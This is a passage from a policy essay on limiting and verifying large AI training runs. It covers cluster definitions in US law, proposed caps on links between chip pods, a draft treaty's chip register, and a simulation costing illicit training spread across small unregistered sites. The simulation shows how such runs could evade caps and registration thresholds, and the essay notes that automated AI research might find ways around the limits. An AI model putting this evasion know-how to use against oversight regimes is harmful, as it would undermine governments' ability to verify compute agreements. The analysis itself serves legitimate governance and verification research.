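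The DeepSeek run is poor evidence that limits on links do not work. Its 2,048 chips formed one cluster, and the network between servers ran at the same speed that an American company would have used. Nothing had to cross between distant sites, so a ban on joining data centres would not have affected the run. A cap on links between pods would have affected it greatly. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that, for the equally large DeepSeek-R1, one ordinary exchange of gradients at 1 megabyte per second would take more than two weeks. The H800 run did not involve low-communication training, so it does not show whether DeepSeek's engineers could have used that method to get around such a cap.

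The run also used little compute, about 1/150 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and a third of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It shows how much a developer can do at a single modest site.

### How American rules have defined a cluster

The second precedent is President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023). It required companies to tell the government about large models and large computing clusters. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if it met all of the following conditions:

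- its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter";
- data centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them "transitively", so that if machine A had such a link to B, and B to C, all three belonged together;
- it could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

That capacity corresponds to about 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would take 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, the order's separate threshold for reporting a model. The owner had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power, but the order did not forbid any cluster or connection.

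Under the co-location condition, linked sites did not count as one cluster. Two data centres with 60,000 H100s each, joined by fibre, could together perform 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, but their owner would have had no cluster to report because neither site reached the threshold alone. Larger sites would have counted as separate clusters. In Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run, which uses 23 sites with around 160,000 chips each, the owner would have reported 23 clusters but would not have had to say that they were training a model together.

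The model threshold partly closed this gap for American developers, because it applied to any run above 10^26 operations, wherever it took place. The gap was wider for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring those companies to report foreign customers' large training runs. Under the interim test, a run counted as large only if it used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a co-located cluster of the size above. A foreign customer's run split between the two 60,000-chip sites would not have met that test.

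US export law also defines a supercomputer partly by the space it occupies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition covers systems that can perform 100 petaflops at double precision (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second), or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. That is about 1,200 cubic metres, the volume of a hall 20 metres by 15 with a 4-metre ceiling. When a commenter asked whether the type of interconnect mattered, the Bureau answered that a supercomputer typically has thousands of cores in the same location, joined by a high-speed network. The definition excludes computers joined over long distances by the internet.

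The Commerce Department proposed its own definition of a cluster in September 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have had to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The capacity threshold stayed at 10^20 operations per second, but the network speed threshold rose to 300 gigabits per second. The summary includes no condition about location, and without one, two sites could count as a single cluster if the links between them were fast enough.

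California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, contained a definition of that kind. It kept the order's thresholds of 100 gigabits per second and 10^20 operations per second but dropped the co-location requirement. Operators of such clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a large model, and be able to shut down those customers' use of it. A company could still have argued that fibre between two campuses was not "data center networking", the term used in the bill.

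| Definition | Where the machines must be | Network speed | Capacity (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer, US export rules | Within 41,600 cubic feet | None specified | 10^17 at double precision or 2 × 10^17 at single |
| Executive Order 14110 | One data centre | Over 100 gigabits/s | 10^20 |
| 2024 proposed rule, as Akin Gump summarises it | No condition mentioned | 300 gigabits/s or more | 10^20 |
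| California Senate Bill 1047 (vetoed) | No condition | Over 100 gigabits/s | 10^20 |

None of the three cluster definitions is in force today. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. As of November 2024, AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies, listed the proposed rule as not finalised in its entry on the *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. No final version seems to have followed.

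Legislators could borrow some of this wording for an isolation requirement, but they would need to change the speeds. These definitions exclude groups of machines whose networks are slower than the stated speed, so an operator with 200-gigabit links would have been outside the 2024 proposal. Low-communication training is designed for networks much slower than 100 gigabits per second, which is 100,000 times the cap that Scher and Thiergart propose for a pod. An isolation requirement would therefore have to set a far lower speed or define clusters by whether their machines work on the same training run.

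### Rules that count computing power and ignore links

The Biden administration made the other large American attempt to regulate where AI chips go when it issued the AI Diffusion rule in January 2025. The rule divided countries into groups and capped how much computing power companies could export to most countries without special approval, at about 50,000 H100-equivalents per country over several years. Cloud companies with that approval had to keep most of their computing power in the United States and close allies, and could put no more than 7% in any one of the other countries. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. None of these limits depended on how data centres were connected, so a company that stayed within its quotas could have linked sites in several countries for one training run. The Commerce Department announced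 in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply with most of it.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to notify the European Commission, test the models and reduce their risks. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also write and publish a safety framework.

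Neither law regulates connections. This makes them harder to evade than the cluster definitions in one respect, because the total for a training run is the same however many sites it uses. But a developer can comply with both laws and still train a model of any size across any number of linked sites.

A 2024 European regulation on energy efficiency requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their incoming and outgoing bandwidth and data traffic every year, along with their energy and water use. These annual totals could not reveal a training run, because they do not separate gradients from users' requests or show which sites exchanged data. But the regulation does give European regulators some experience of asking for such figures.

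In the United States, federal policy currently favours building more data centre infrastructure. A July 2025 executive order (Federal Register, 2025) defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data generation. The definition does not distinguish training from inference, and it applies to each facility separately. The order speeds up permits for these projects and, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), directs the Commerce Department to offer loans, grants and tax incentives. Networking equipment also qualifies.

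## The case for limiting the links

Since no law requires isolation, the case for it comes mainly from researchers who study how governments could verify agreements about AI. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments should stop or delay some training runs.
2. Those runs need many chips that exchange data quickly.
3. Serving existing models does not.
4. A limit on the links between chips can therefore stop such runs without interrupting existing services.

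### The premises

Whether governments should stop any training run is a judgement about risk. Scher and Thiergart start from the view, which they say a growing number of experts hold, that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, including human extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would limit the size of training runs while letting people keep using today's AI systems. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI down would outweigh the drawbacks, but they want the United States to speed up work on verification technology so that the option exists. A government could therefore fund research on link limits before deciding whether to stop any training run.

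Supporters also have to assume that larger training runs are more dangerous. Scher and Thiergart claim only that size is sometimes a proxy for risk. They suggest that an international body might ideally approve each project based on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. But they think AI safety is too poorly understood for that at present, so they use a threshold of computing power instead. Some dangerous models would stay below any such threshold. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give specialised military AI as an example and say that governments will probably need other policies for it.

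The two premises about traffic are empirical. Large runs need fast links when pretraining is done the way companies do it today. For the argument to hold, slow links need only make such a run much longer. Scher and Thiergart want it to take about 100 times as long, so a 100-day run would take 27 years. Sarbakysh and Moskvin use the same factor to answer the objection that a patient developer could train for longer. But they describe the gap between training and inference traffic as an assumption that is true at present, and name progress in low-communication training as the main threat to it.

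Google's total traffic offers a rough check on the claim about inference. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that Google had about 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. That is about 185 million tokens per second, or about 6,200 for each rack of roughly 100 chips. At about three bytes per token, each rack takes in about 20 kilobytes per second, which is below the essay's proposed cap of 100 kilobytes per second in each direction.

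This average is lower than the traffic of a rack that only serves users, because some of Google's chips were training models. If a quarter of them were serving users, those racks would take in 80 kilobytes per second, and more at busy hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, 1.4 megabytes per second for 72 chips, is far higher, partly because they assumed the chips work near their top speed. Even that is tiny compared with ordinary pretraining traffic, so the premise holds for text. The estimates differ much more on how low a cap can go before it slows legitimate services.

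The conclusion also depends on two conditions that the premises leave out. The limits must cover nearly all the chips that could take part in a prohibited run, and operators must be unable to evade the limits.

### Advantages over other controls

Sastry and colleagues explain that chips are convenient to regulate because large numbers of them are hard to hide and easy to count, a few companies dominate their production, and a government can keep them from a particular user, which is much harder with data or algorithms. American export controls already restrict chips in this way. However, a buyer who cannot get a chip cannot use it for anything, including running an existing model. A limit on networking is more targeted, because the owner keeps the chip and loses only the ability to combine it with thousands of others.

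Sastry and colleagues list "compute caps", which would work through physical limits on networking between chips, as one way to enforce AI rules. They do not endorse the idea as a group, and say they differ considerably on which of the mechanisms in their paper, if any, would be desirable. For every control on computing power, they recommend that governments exempt small-scale computing, review the control periodically, and use it only for risks that justify acting before harm has occurred. A limit at the edge of a 128-chip pod would fit the exemption for small-scale computing fairly well, since a laboratory with fewer than 128 chips could keep them all in one pod and would hardly be affected.

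Supporters also argue that link limits could be ready sooner than the alternatives because they need no new chips. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, governments could probably verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme in the report requires building special verification hardware and installing it in the data centres. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, by contrast, say that their software monitors and limiters could be deployed immediately.

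However, a dishonest operator could falsify this software's reports, so they see it as a way to build confidence within one country and call it "not viable for production". Scher and Thiergart's physical switch would be much harder to falsify, but it would take longer to introduce and need inspectors. A rival government would therefore not trust the cheapest and fastest version.

Another claimed advantage is secrecy. Checking a limit requires measuring only the amount and rate of traffic, so the operator can encrypt everything that crosses the boundary. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that traffic records might still reveal something about the models, but think operators could easily prevent this. Network taps, by contrast, usually copy the content as well. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and proposes sending human auditors into the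 AI companies. Most of these companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and log computing jobs. Auditors with access to those records could probably spot a prohibited run easily, but they would also see most of the company's research.

Governments have refused inspections over the risk of spying before. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the early 1963 negotiations over a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections, which would also have created opportunities for spying. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. They failed to agree on this and other points, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

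Link limits reduce this problem but don't remove it. Scher and Thiergart's version still requires random inspections inside data centres and monitoring of the companies that supply the network equipment. The inspectors would learn where the chips are and how the operator has connected them.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin add that people without technical training can understand a limit, which may help win public support, and that a simple mechanism offers fewer points of attack and fewer chances for mistakes. These points hold for the principle of a limit, but choosing the number is harder. The caps in existing proposals differ by a factor of several thousand.

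Companies could also start voluntarily by measuring their traffic and publishing the results. A later law could make these measurements compulsory and require outsiders to check them. Some companies already limit bandwidth to protect their model weights from theft. A leading model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a slow outside connection delays anyone trying to steal them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic includes such limits in its security measures, and they expect work on preventing theft to help prevent distributed training, and vice versa.

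Limits against distributed training would have to differ from limits against theft, though. Scher and Thiergart point out that if one exchange of gradients took ten hours, that might be enough to discourage training across pods, whereas a thief who needed ten hours to copy the weights would still get them. Limits against theft also tend to apply at the boundary of a whole data centre, so they would not affect a training run inside it.

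### A stopgap between rivals

Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with an agreement on AI development. Link limits would help with one part of this verification. The two governments would first locate each other's AI chips, then rule out facilities that could not support a large training run, and finally check what the remaining chips were doing. Each country would then try to show that the chips it had not accounted for could not have carried out a prohibited run. Scher and Thiergart call the record-keeping behind this "compute accounting".

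Suppose that a country has declared a million H100-equivalents and that 950,000 of them are in pods with verified limits. At 40% utilisation, the other 50,000 could perform

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP

in 100 days, about a third of what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The country could thus show that it had not repeated a run of that size in that time, provided that the limits worked and it had declared all its chips. If the agreement prohibited runs above 10^25 FLOP, it would have to account for all but about 2,900 chips.

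The alternative to such checks may be to switch the chips off. In the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the verification tools are not ready. Once the tools were ready, the data centres could restart, which would make an agreement cheaper for both sides and, in David's view, more likely.

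*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes how a stopgap might give engineers time to develop security features inside the chips, which would be harder to defeat. With a year of preparation, governments could securely disconnect the fast cables between racks or install devices that limit bandwidth. If these restrictions then held training back for another year, engineers would have had two years in all.

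However, the essay's author does not expect link limits alone to provide that extra year. Reinforcement learning needs so little communication that training might hardly slow down. The estimate of a year assumes at least one stricter measure, such as proof that more than 95% of the computation serves the declared model, or wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. When the essay was written, the author knew of nobody who had demonstrated these measures at the necessary level, but in a later note thought it feasible to develop them at short notice.

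Even a limit that worked would be better as a temporary measure than a permanent one, because it would be easy to undo. Scher and Thiergart compare the risk of reversal to the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, and think restrictions meant to last for decades would need something more permanent than network equipment. They add that most alternatives would face a similar problem, because a determined state could build its own unregulated chips in that time.

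In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to proceed at a pace that safety measures can match. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he does not want to halt training and that President Trump opposes a slowdown. Trump's meeting with President Xi Jinping that month produced an "incident line" for AI emergencies but no agreement to slow down, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*.

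Some people doubt that the United States needs such an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. On that estimate, the United States could restrict its own companies and probably keep its lead. Scher and Thiergart also say that domestic regulation might be enough for a while if export controls and strong security preserved the American lead. An American regulator could demand records and code from American companies, so the secrecy that link limits offer would matter less than it does between rival states.

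### What supporters concede

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call link limits promising but list several major drawbacks. Besides the doubts about reinforcement learning and falsified reports, they accept that an operator might pass data through channels that the limits do not cover. They add that companies use many of their chips for experiments, whose traffic may differ from that of a final training run or a public service. They tested neither these experiments nor non-AI work such as weather simulation. The argument's premises compare large training runs with inference and do not cover how a limit would affect these other uses.

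A limit also cannot show which model the chips are running. A model trained in breach of the agreement looks the same from outside the pod as a permitted one, so anyone who obtained it could run it on chips that complied with the limits.

This weakness grows as AI systems take over research. Fist and colleagues are chiefly concerned with the automation of AI research and development. A model doing research is performing inference, which link limits deliberately do not restrict. As well as limiting training, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would therefore prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

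Automated research could also undermine the limits directly, by finding training methods that need less communication. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that finding ways around the stricter measures would take at least a year, but says "all bets are off" if an agreement begins when AI systems can already develop new algorithms quickly.

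## The case for registering chips and clusters instead

A limit on links works only at sites the regulator knows about. A developer might evade it by spreading a prohibited run over many small, undeclared sites connected by ordinary internet service. Some researchers who want governments to be able to stop large training runs therefore put more emphasis on tracking AI chips, so that governments know who owns them, where they are and what they are used for.

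*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, adds to Sastry and colleagues' reasons for starting with chips: developers need ever more of them. The computing power used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. But chips are easy to monitor only in large concentrations, and a developer may split them among small sites. A register therefore has to define how large a group of chips needs to be before it must be registered.

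### The draft treaty's definition of a cluster

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took. It also prohibits further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. The drafters call these numbers best guesses.

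To enforce the limits, the draft requires governments to register and monitor every "covered chip cluster", meaning any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Chips belong to the same cluster if any of these conditions holds:

- they are in the same place;
- the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second;
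- they are networked to perform workloads together.

Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would be a covered cluster, and so would a single one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. A cluster exactly at the limit could not do much by itself. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, it would need about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and about five years to perform 10^24. (The drafters give around a week for 10^22, which assumes that the chips run at full speed.)

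The drafters chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than almost any connection outside a data centre, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. But low-communication training needs far less than that, and the threshold is 25,000 times the cap that Scher and Thiergart propose for a pod. The third condition is meant to cover such training. It applies at any speed and distance, unlike the American cluster definitions, which all depend on a minimum network speed.

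Governments would have 120 days to find all covered clusters and move them into declared facilities. The register would list the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and their interconnects, and would be updated at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and could not scrap any without supervision. The drafters want the chips in known buildings because today's chips lack the security features that remote monitoring would need. They expect developing adequate features to take another two to five years.

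### Rahman's simulation

The third condition already makes it illegal to train a large model across many small sites, but inspectors might not be able to find the sites or prove what they were used for. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the owner of one such site could deny taking part in anything prohibited. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, built a simulation to estimate how large a training run such sites could support and how much the hardware would cost.

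In the simulation, each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents, so none has to register. The sites connect to each other at 100 megabits per second with a delay of 100 milliseconds. Rahman simulates only pretraining, because the later stages need less communication. The run may last up to 740 days.

The time limit comes from a formula that Epoch AI published in 2022:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. A run longer than T would lose to one that started later with better chips, better algorithms and more money. At today's rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under the treaty hardware would improve by 6% a year, software by 50% and spending by 3%, which gives two years. A treaty that succeeded in slowing progress would therefore also give violators more time.

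Rahman maintains that the conclusions still hold under a six-month limit, but the costs would rise. The same chips do a quarter of the work in a quarter of the time, so the developer would need at least four times as many.

Spreading a run over many sites wastes some of the computation. Rahman multiplies the total number of operations by an efficiency factor η to find how much a single well-connected site would have needed to do the same training:

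η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act.

- η_H is the loss from working alone for H steps between exchanges. Rahman models it as 1 − α × log10(H). For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so 50 steps between exchanges give 0.91.
- η_comp is the loss from compressing the updates. It is 0.99 at 150-fold compression, a value based on Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that its developers trained over the internet.
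- η_rep is the loss from averaging the updates of many copies, each of which has learned from different data and may be heading towards a different solution. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and is the largest loss in most of the simulated runs.
- η_act is the loss from compressing activations when several sites share one copy of the model. It is 1 when each site has a whole copy.

A further factor, χ, adjusts for model size. A small site has little memory, so it can hold only a fairly small model. A developer who uses a very large amount of computation there trains that model on far more text than is efficient. A larger model trained on less text would have reached the same quality with fewer operations, and χ is the number of operations it would have needed divided by the number actually used.

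| Size of run (FLOP) | Legal threshold at that level | Sites | η | Hardware cost | Single-site compute for an equally good model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Draft treaty's prohibition | 2 | 0.80 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 34 | 0.37 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | California Senate Bill 53 | 4,706 | 0.39 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The cheapest arrangement for the first row slightly overshoots its target. The costs cover chips, servers and networking but leave out electricity, premises and staff. All three runs use 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chips' speed.

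Two unregistered sites could thus break the treaty's central prohibition for less than $2 million. The run in the third row is much less alarming than its size suggests. It costs more than 120 times as much as the second, and the resulting model would be only as good as one from an efficient run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Rahman considers χ too harsh when the excess of text is modest, because companies deliberately train small models for longer to make them cheaper to run. But the model in the third row would be trained on 51 times the efficient amount of text for its size.

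It is also doubtful that so much text exists. The simulated model has 180 billion parameters. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, and allowing for the computation lost to inefficiency, the run would process

10^26 / 0.39 / (6 × 180 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^14 tokens,

about 16 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Rahman assumes that the developer never has to reuse text and acknowledges that this is generous.

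### How far the simulation extrapolates

Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to published experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies. The simulated runs use models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B, the largest published run with these methods, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Rahman counts it as support for the simulation because it lost almost no quality despite compressing its updates far more than the original settings assumed.

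The three results depend on extrapolation to different degrees. The run of 10^24 FLOP has the best-supported cost, because it needs only two copies of a model not much bigger than Covenant-72B and about twice as much computation as Covenant-72B used. The run of 10^25 FLOP uses 34 copies, twice as many as any of the experiments. The run of 10^26 FLOP uses more than 2,000 copies and also splits each copy between sites, which is the part of the simulation most sensitive to its assumptions. Rahman calls the precise values above 10^26 substantially uncertain but considers it a robust finding that such runs can cross the legal thresholds. That seems right for the first two runs, but the cost of the third could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

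### What slower connections would cost

Rahman also varied the speed of the connections for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

| Connection at each site | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit/s | 16 | $13 million |
| 300 megabits/s | 23 | $19 million |
| 100 megabits/s | 34 | $31 million |
| 30 megabits/s | 168 | $119 million |
| 10 megabits/s | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |

At 100 megabits per second, the hardware costs about three times as much as it would for the same run on a single site. Reducing the speed from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits slightly more than doubles the cost, while reducing it from 100 to 10 megabits multiplies the cost by 90. Part of that increase comes from a change of method, because at 10 megabits the cheapest arrangement splits each copy of the model between sites. This makes the 10-megabit result less certain than the others. The delay hardly matters at any of these speeds,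 because sending an update takes far longer.

Rahman rejects bandwidth caps, even though these results seem to support them. The problem is undeclared sites. Such a site holds several hundred thousand dollars' worth of chips, so its owner can easily afford a good internet connection, and internet providers have too many customers to check them all. Average American broadband, at 310 megabits per second for downloads and 57 for uploads, is already fast enough to keep the cost of the 10^25 run at about $31 million. A cap would have to slow everyone's connection to far below today's speeds, which Rahman considers politically unacceptable.

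None of this applies to a declared data centre. The regulator knows the operator and the building, and can put the cap on the site's own equipment without affecting anyone else's internet service. For declared sites, Rahman's table is evidence for strict caps and against loose ones. Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 megabit per second is a tenth of the slowest speed in the table. Lucid Computing's cap of 1 gigabit per second matches the fastest, at which the run costs little more than it would on a single site. The comparison is rough, since the table assumes 16 H100-equivalents per site and the two proposals apply to larger pods.

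Caps and registers therefore suit different chips. A cap restrains the large data centres that a government already knows about, which hold most AI chips, while a register limits how many chips an owner can keep elsewhere, where no cap applies.

### A memory threshold

Rahman's first remedy is to change the definition of a cluster. The draft treaty originally counted only computing speed, but some chips have much more memory than others of the same speed. A site below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents could have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, more than three times as much as 16 actual H100s, and so train a much larger model. MIRI has therefore amended the definition so that a cluster also has to register if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, which is what 16 H100s have.

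According to Rahman, this reduces the largest model that fits on one unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. The developer would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. The cost of a 10^25 FLOP run rises by about 50%, to roughly $46 million. MIRI's summary, published a month before the full paper, says the change nearly doubles the cost. Few legitimate owners would be affected, since a standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes.

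The amendment would not affect the cheapest violation, the simulated 10^24 run. Its two sites have no more than 1,280 gigabytes each, so they would remain unregistered and the run would still cost $1.6 million. Rahman claims only that the threshold makes large violations more expensive and leaves more sites for investigators to find, not that it prevents violations.

### Registers, location checks and inspections

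Rahman assesses the possible measures separately for private developers and for states, which can use their own agencies to protect a secret project. The ratings are judgements and do not come from the simulation.

| Measure | Effect on private developers | Effect on states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium |
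| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

A chip register would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap AI chips. It suits this problem because a run spread over many sites needs more chips than the same run in one place. However, the register would have to be nearly complete. Rahman's 10^25 run needs only 544 H100-equivalents, and the 10^24 run needs 32. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* cites reports that at least tens of thousands of Nvidia chips have been smuggled into China. A small fraction of those would be enough for either run, though Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could close the gap with American companies, which own millions of chips. The 10^26 run needs about 75,000 H100-equivalents,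 which would be much harder to assemble unnoticed.

In *The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, Barnett (2026) expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than old ones, because a handful of factories make nearly all new chips. Chips already sold may have no paper trail, and governments may refuse to let anyone count those in military data centres. Barnett also worries that governments expecting a treaty might stockpile chips before it takes effect.

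Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to make sure that none leave, which needs no new technology but does need physical access. Alternatively, inspectors could check remotely where the chips are. In a scheme that Rahman recommends, a trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 5 milliseconds would show that the chip was at most 750 km away. If many chips stopped replying, the authorities would know that something was wrong. But today's chips lack this function, and many could not gain it through an update.

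Rahman also recommends chips that can connect at high speed only to a fixed set of other chips, and expects this to block the traffic that low-communication training relies on. Whether it would depends on how slow the connections outside the set are. Ansari describes a version that allows just under 1 gigabyte per second outside the set, about 80 times as fast as the internet connections in Rahman's main simulation.

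Other measures rely on people. A secret run needs staff to buy, install and maintain the chips, and any of them might report it. Rahman suggests encouraging reports of unauthorised training by copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would apply the same model to violations of chip export controls. Inspections at short notice have a precedent in the visits that the United States and Russia made to each other's nuclear sites from 2011. Finding one site could expose the others, and tax or banking investigators might notice the spending.

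All of these measures work better against larger operations. MIRI argues in its summary that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that somebody would surely reveal it. That is plausible at the scale of today's leading models, but it does not fit Rahman's own figures for the smaller runs, where a few people could look after two sites. These measures therefore protect the treaty's strictest prohibition least.

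The definition would also need to become stricter over time. The draft treaty cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three every year. At that rate, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 5 after one year and to less than one chip after three to offer the same protection. Barnett gives estimates of the yearly reduction ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. Because of this progress, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training, which is much more intrusive than registering chips.

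### Accounting for how chips are used

A register shows where chips are, but not what they are used for, and it may not show who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the computing power that each of the five largest developers uses separately from what it owns, because some of them rent most of their computing power from other companies. Several recent plans therefore add records of how the chips are used.

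The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay developing superintelligence until 2040. The group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends this "Plan A". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending it, lists the plan's rules for chips. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would all have to register and accept inspections. Data centres that train models would publish basic facts such as the size of their runs, and would have to be able to prove that they run the code they claim to. Eventually either government could halt the chips remotely.

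Phones and laptops would stay outside the system. By the plan's estimate, training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's supply, too many to assemble in secret. Astral Codex Ten compares the rules with American controls on addictive medicines and guesses that the plan would raise chip prices by a few percent. Semafor's *View* is sceptical about the politics and compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set their own interests aside.

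A later proposal from the same group needs no agreement with China. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests that the government require AI companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave 5% for making models more capable. In the strictest version, all computing power would go to serving customers, which would stop training but keep existing services running, as an isolation requirement is meant to do. Auditors with almost the same access as employees would check the figures. The group thinks the government could begin with essentially no further preparation. It admits that companies could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently and could save up data for when training resumed.

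*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company would account for its use of chips. The company would log every job, recording the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the user and, depending on the job, the model, code and data involved. It would convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents and separate work that improves the models' capabilities from everything else. About every two weeks, it would publish the share of computing power used for each, and an outside auditor would verify the figures. In a hypothetical example, a company that started with 66% of its computing power on capabilities research would reduce this to 20% and devote 51% to customers.

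This method counts computation even when the chips communicate very little, so it also covers reinforcement learning, where link limits may have little effect. But it shows outsiders far more of the company's work. Somebody also has to decide which research improves capabilities, which Dean and Larsen concede is hard to define. They worry in particular about misclassified research and computing power that a company uses outside its own accounts, because both can distort the figures without anyone lying.

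Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could withstand determined cheating, but they estimate that additional checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total, an owner of a million H100-equivalents could misreport 60,000 of them, enough for about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. Accounts with that margin could show that a company had moved most of its chips from research to customers, but not that it had obeyed a ban on training runs above 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP.

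## The case against any such requirement

Link limits and registers both rest on the assumption that governments can and should restrict large training runs. Opponents object that such rules would spread to computing in general, protect the companies already ahead, and cause any country that adopted them alone to fall behind. An international agreement would largely remove the fear of falling behind, but opponents doubt that it would last, and it would do little to prevent controls from spreading or power from becoming concentrated.

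### Whether governments can regulate AI apart from other computing

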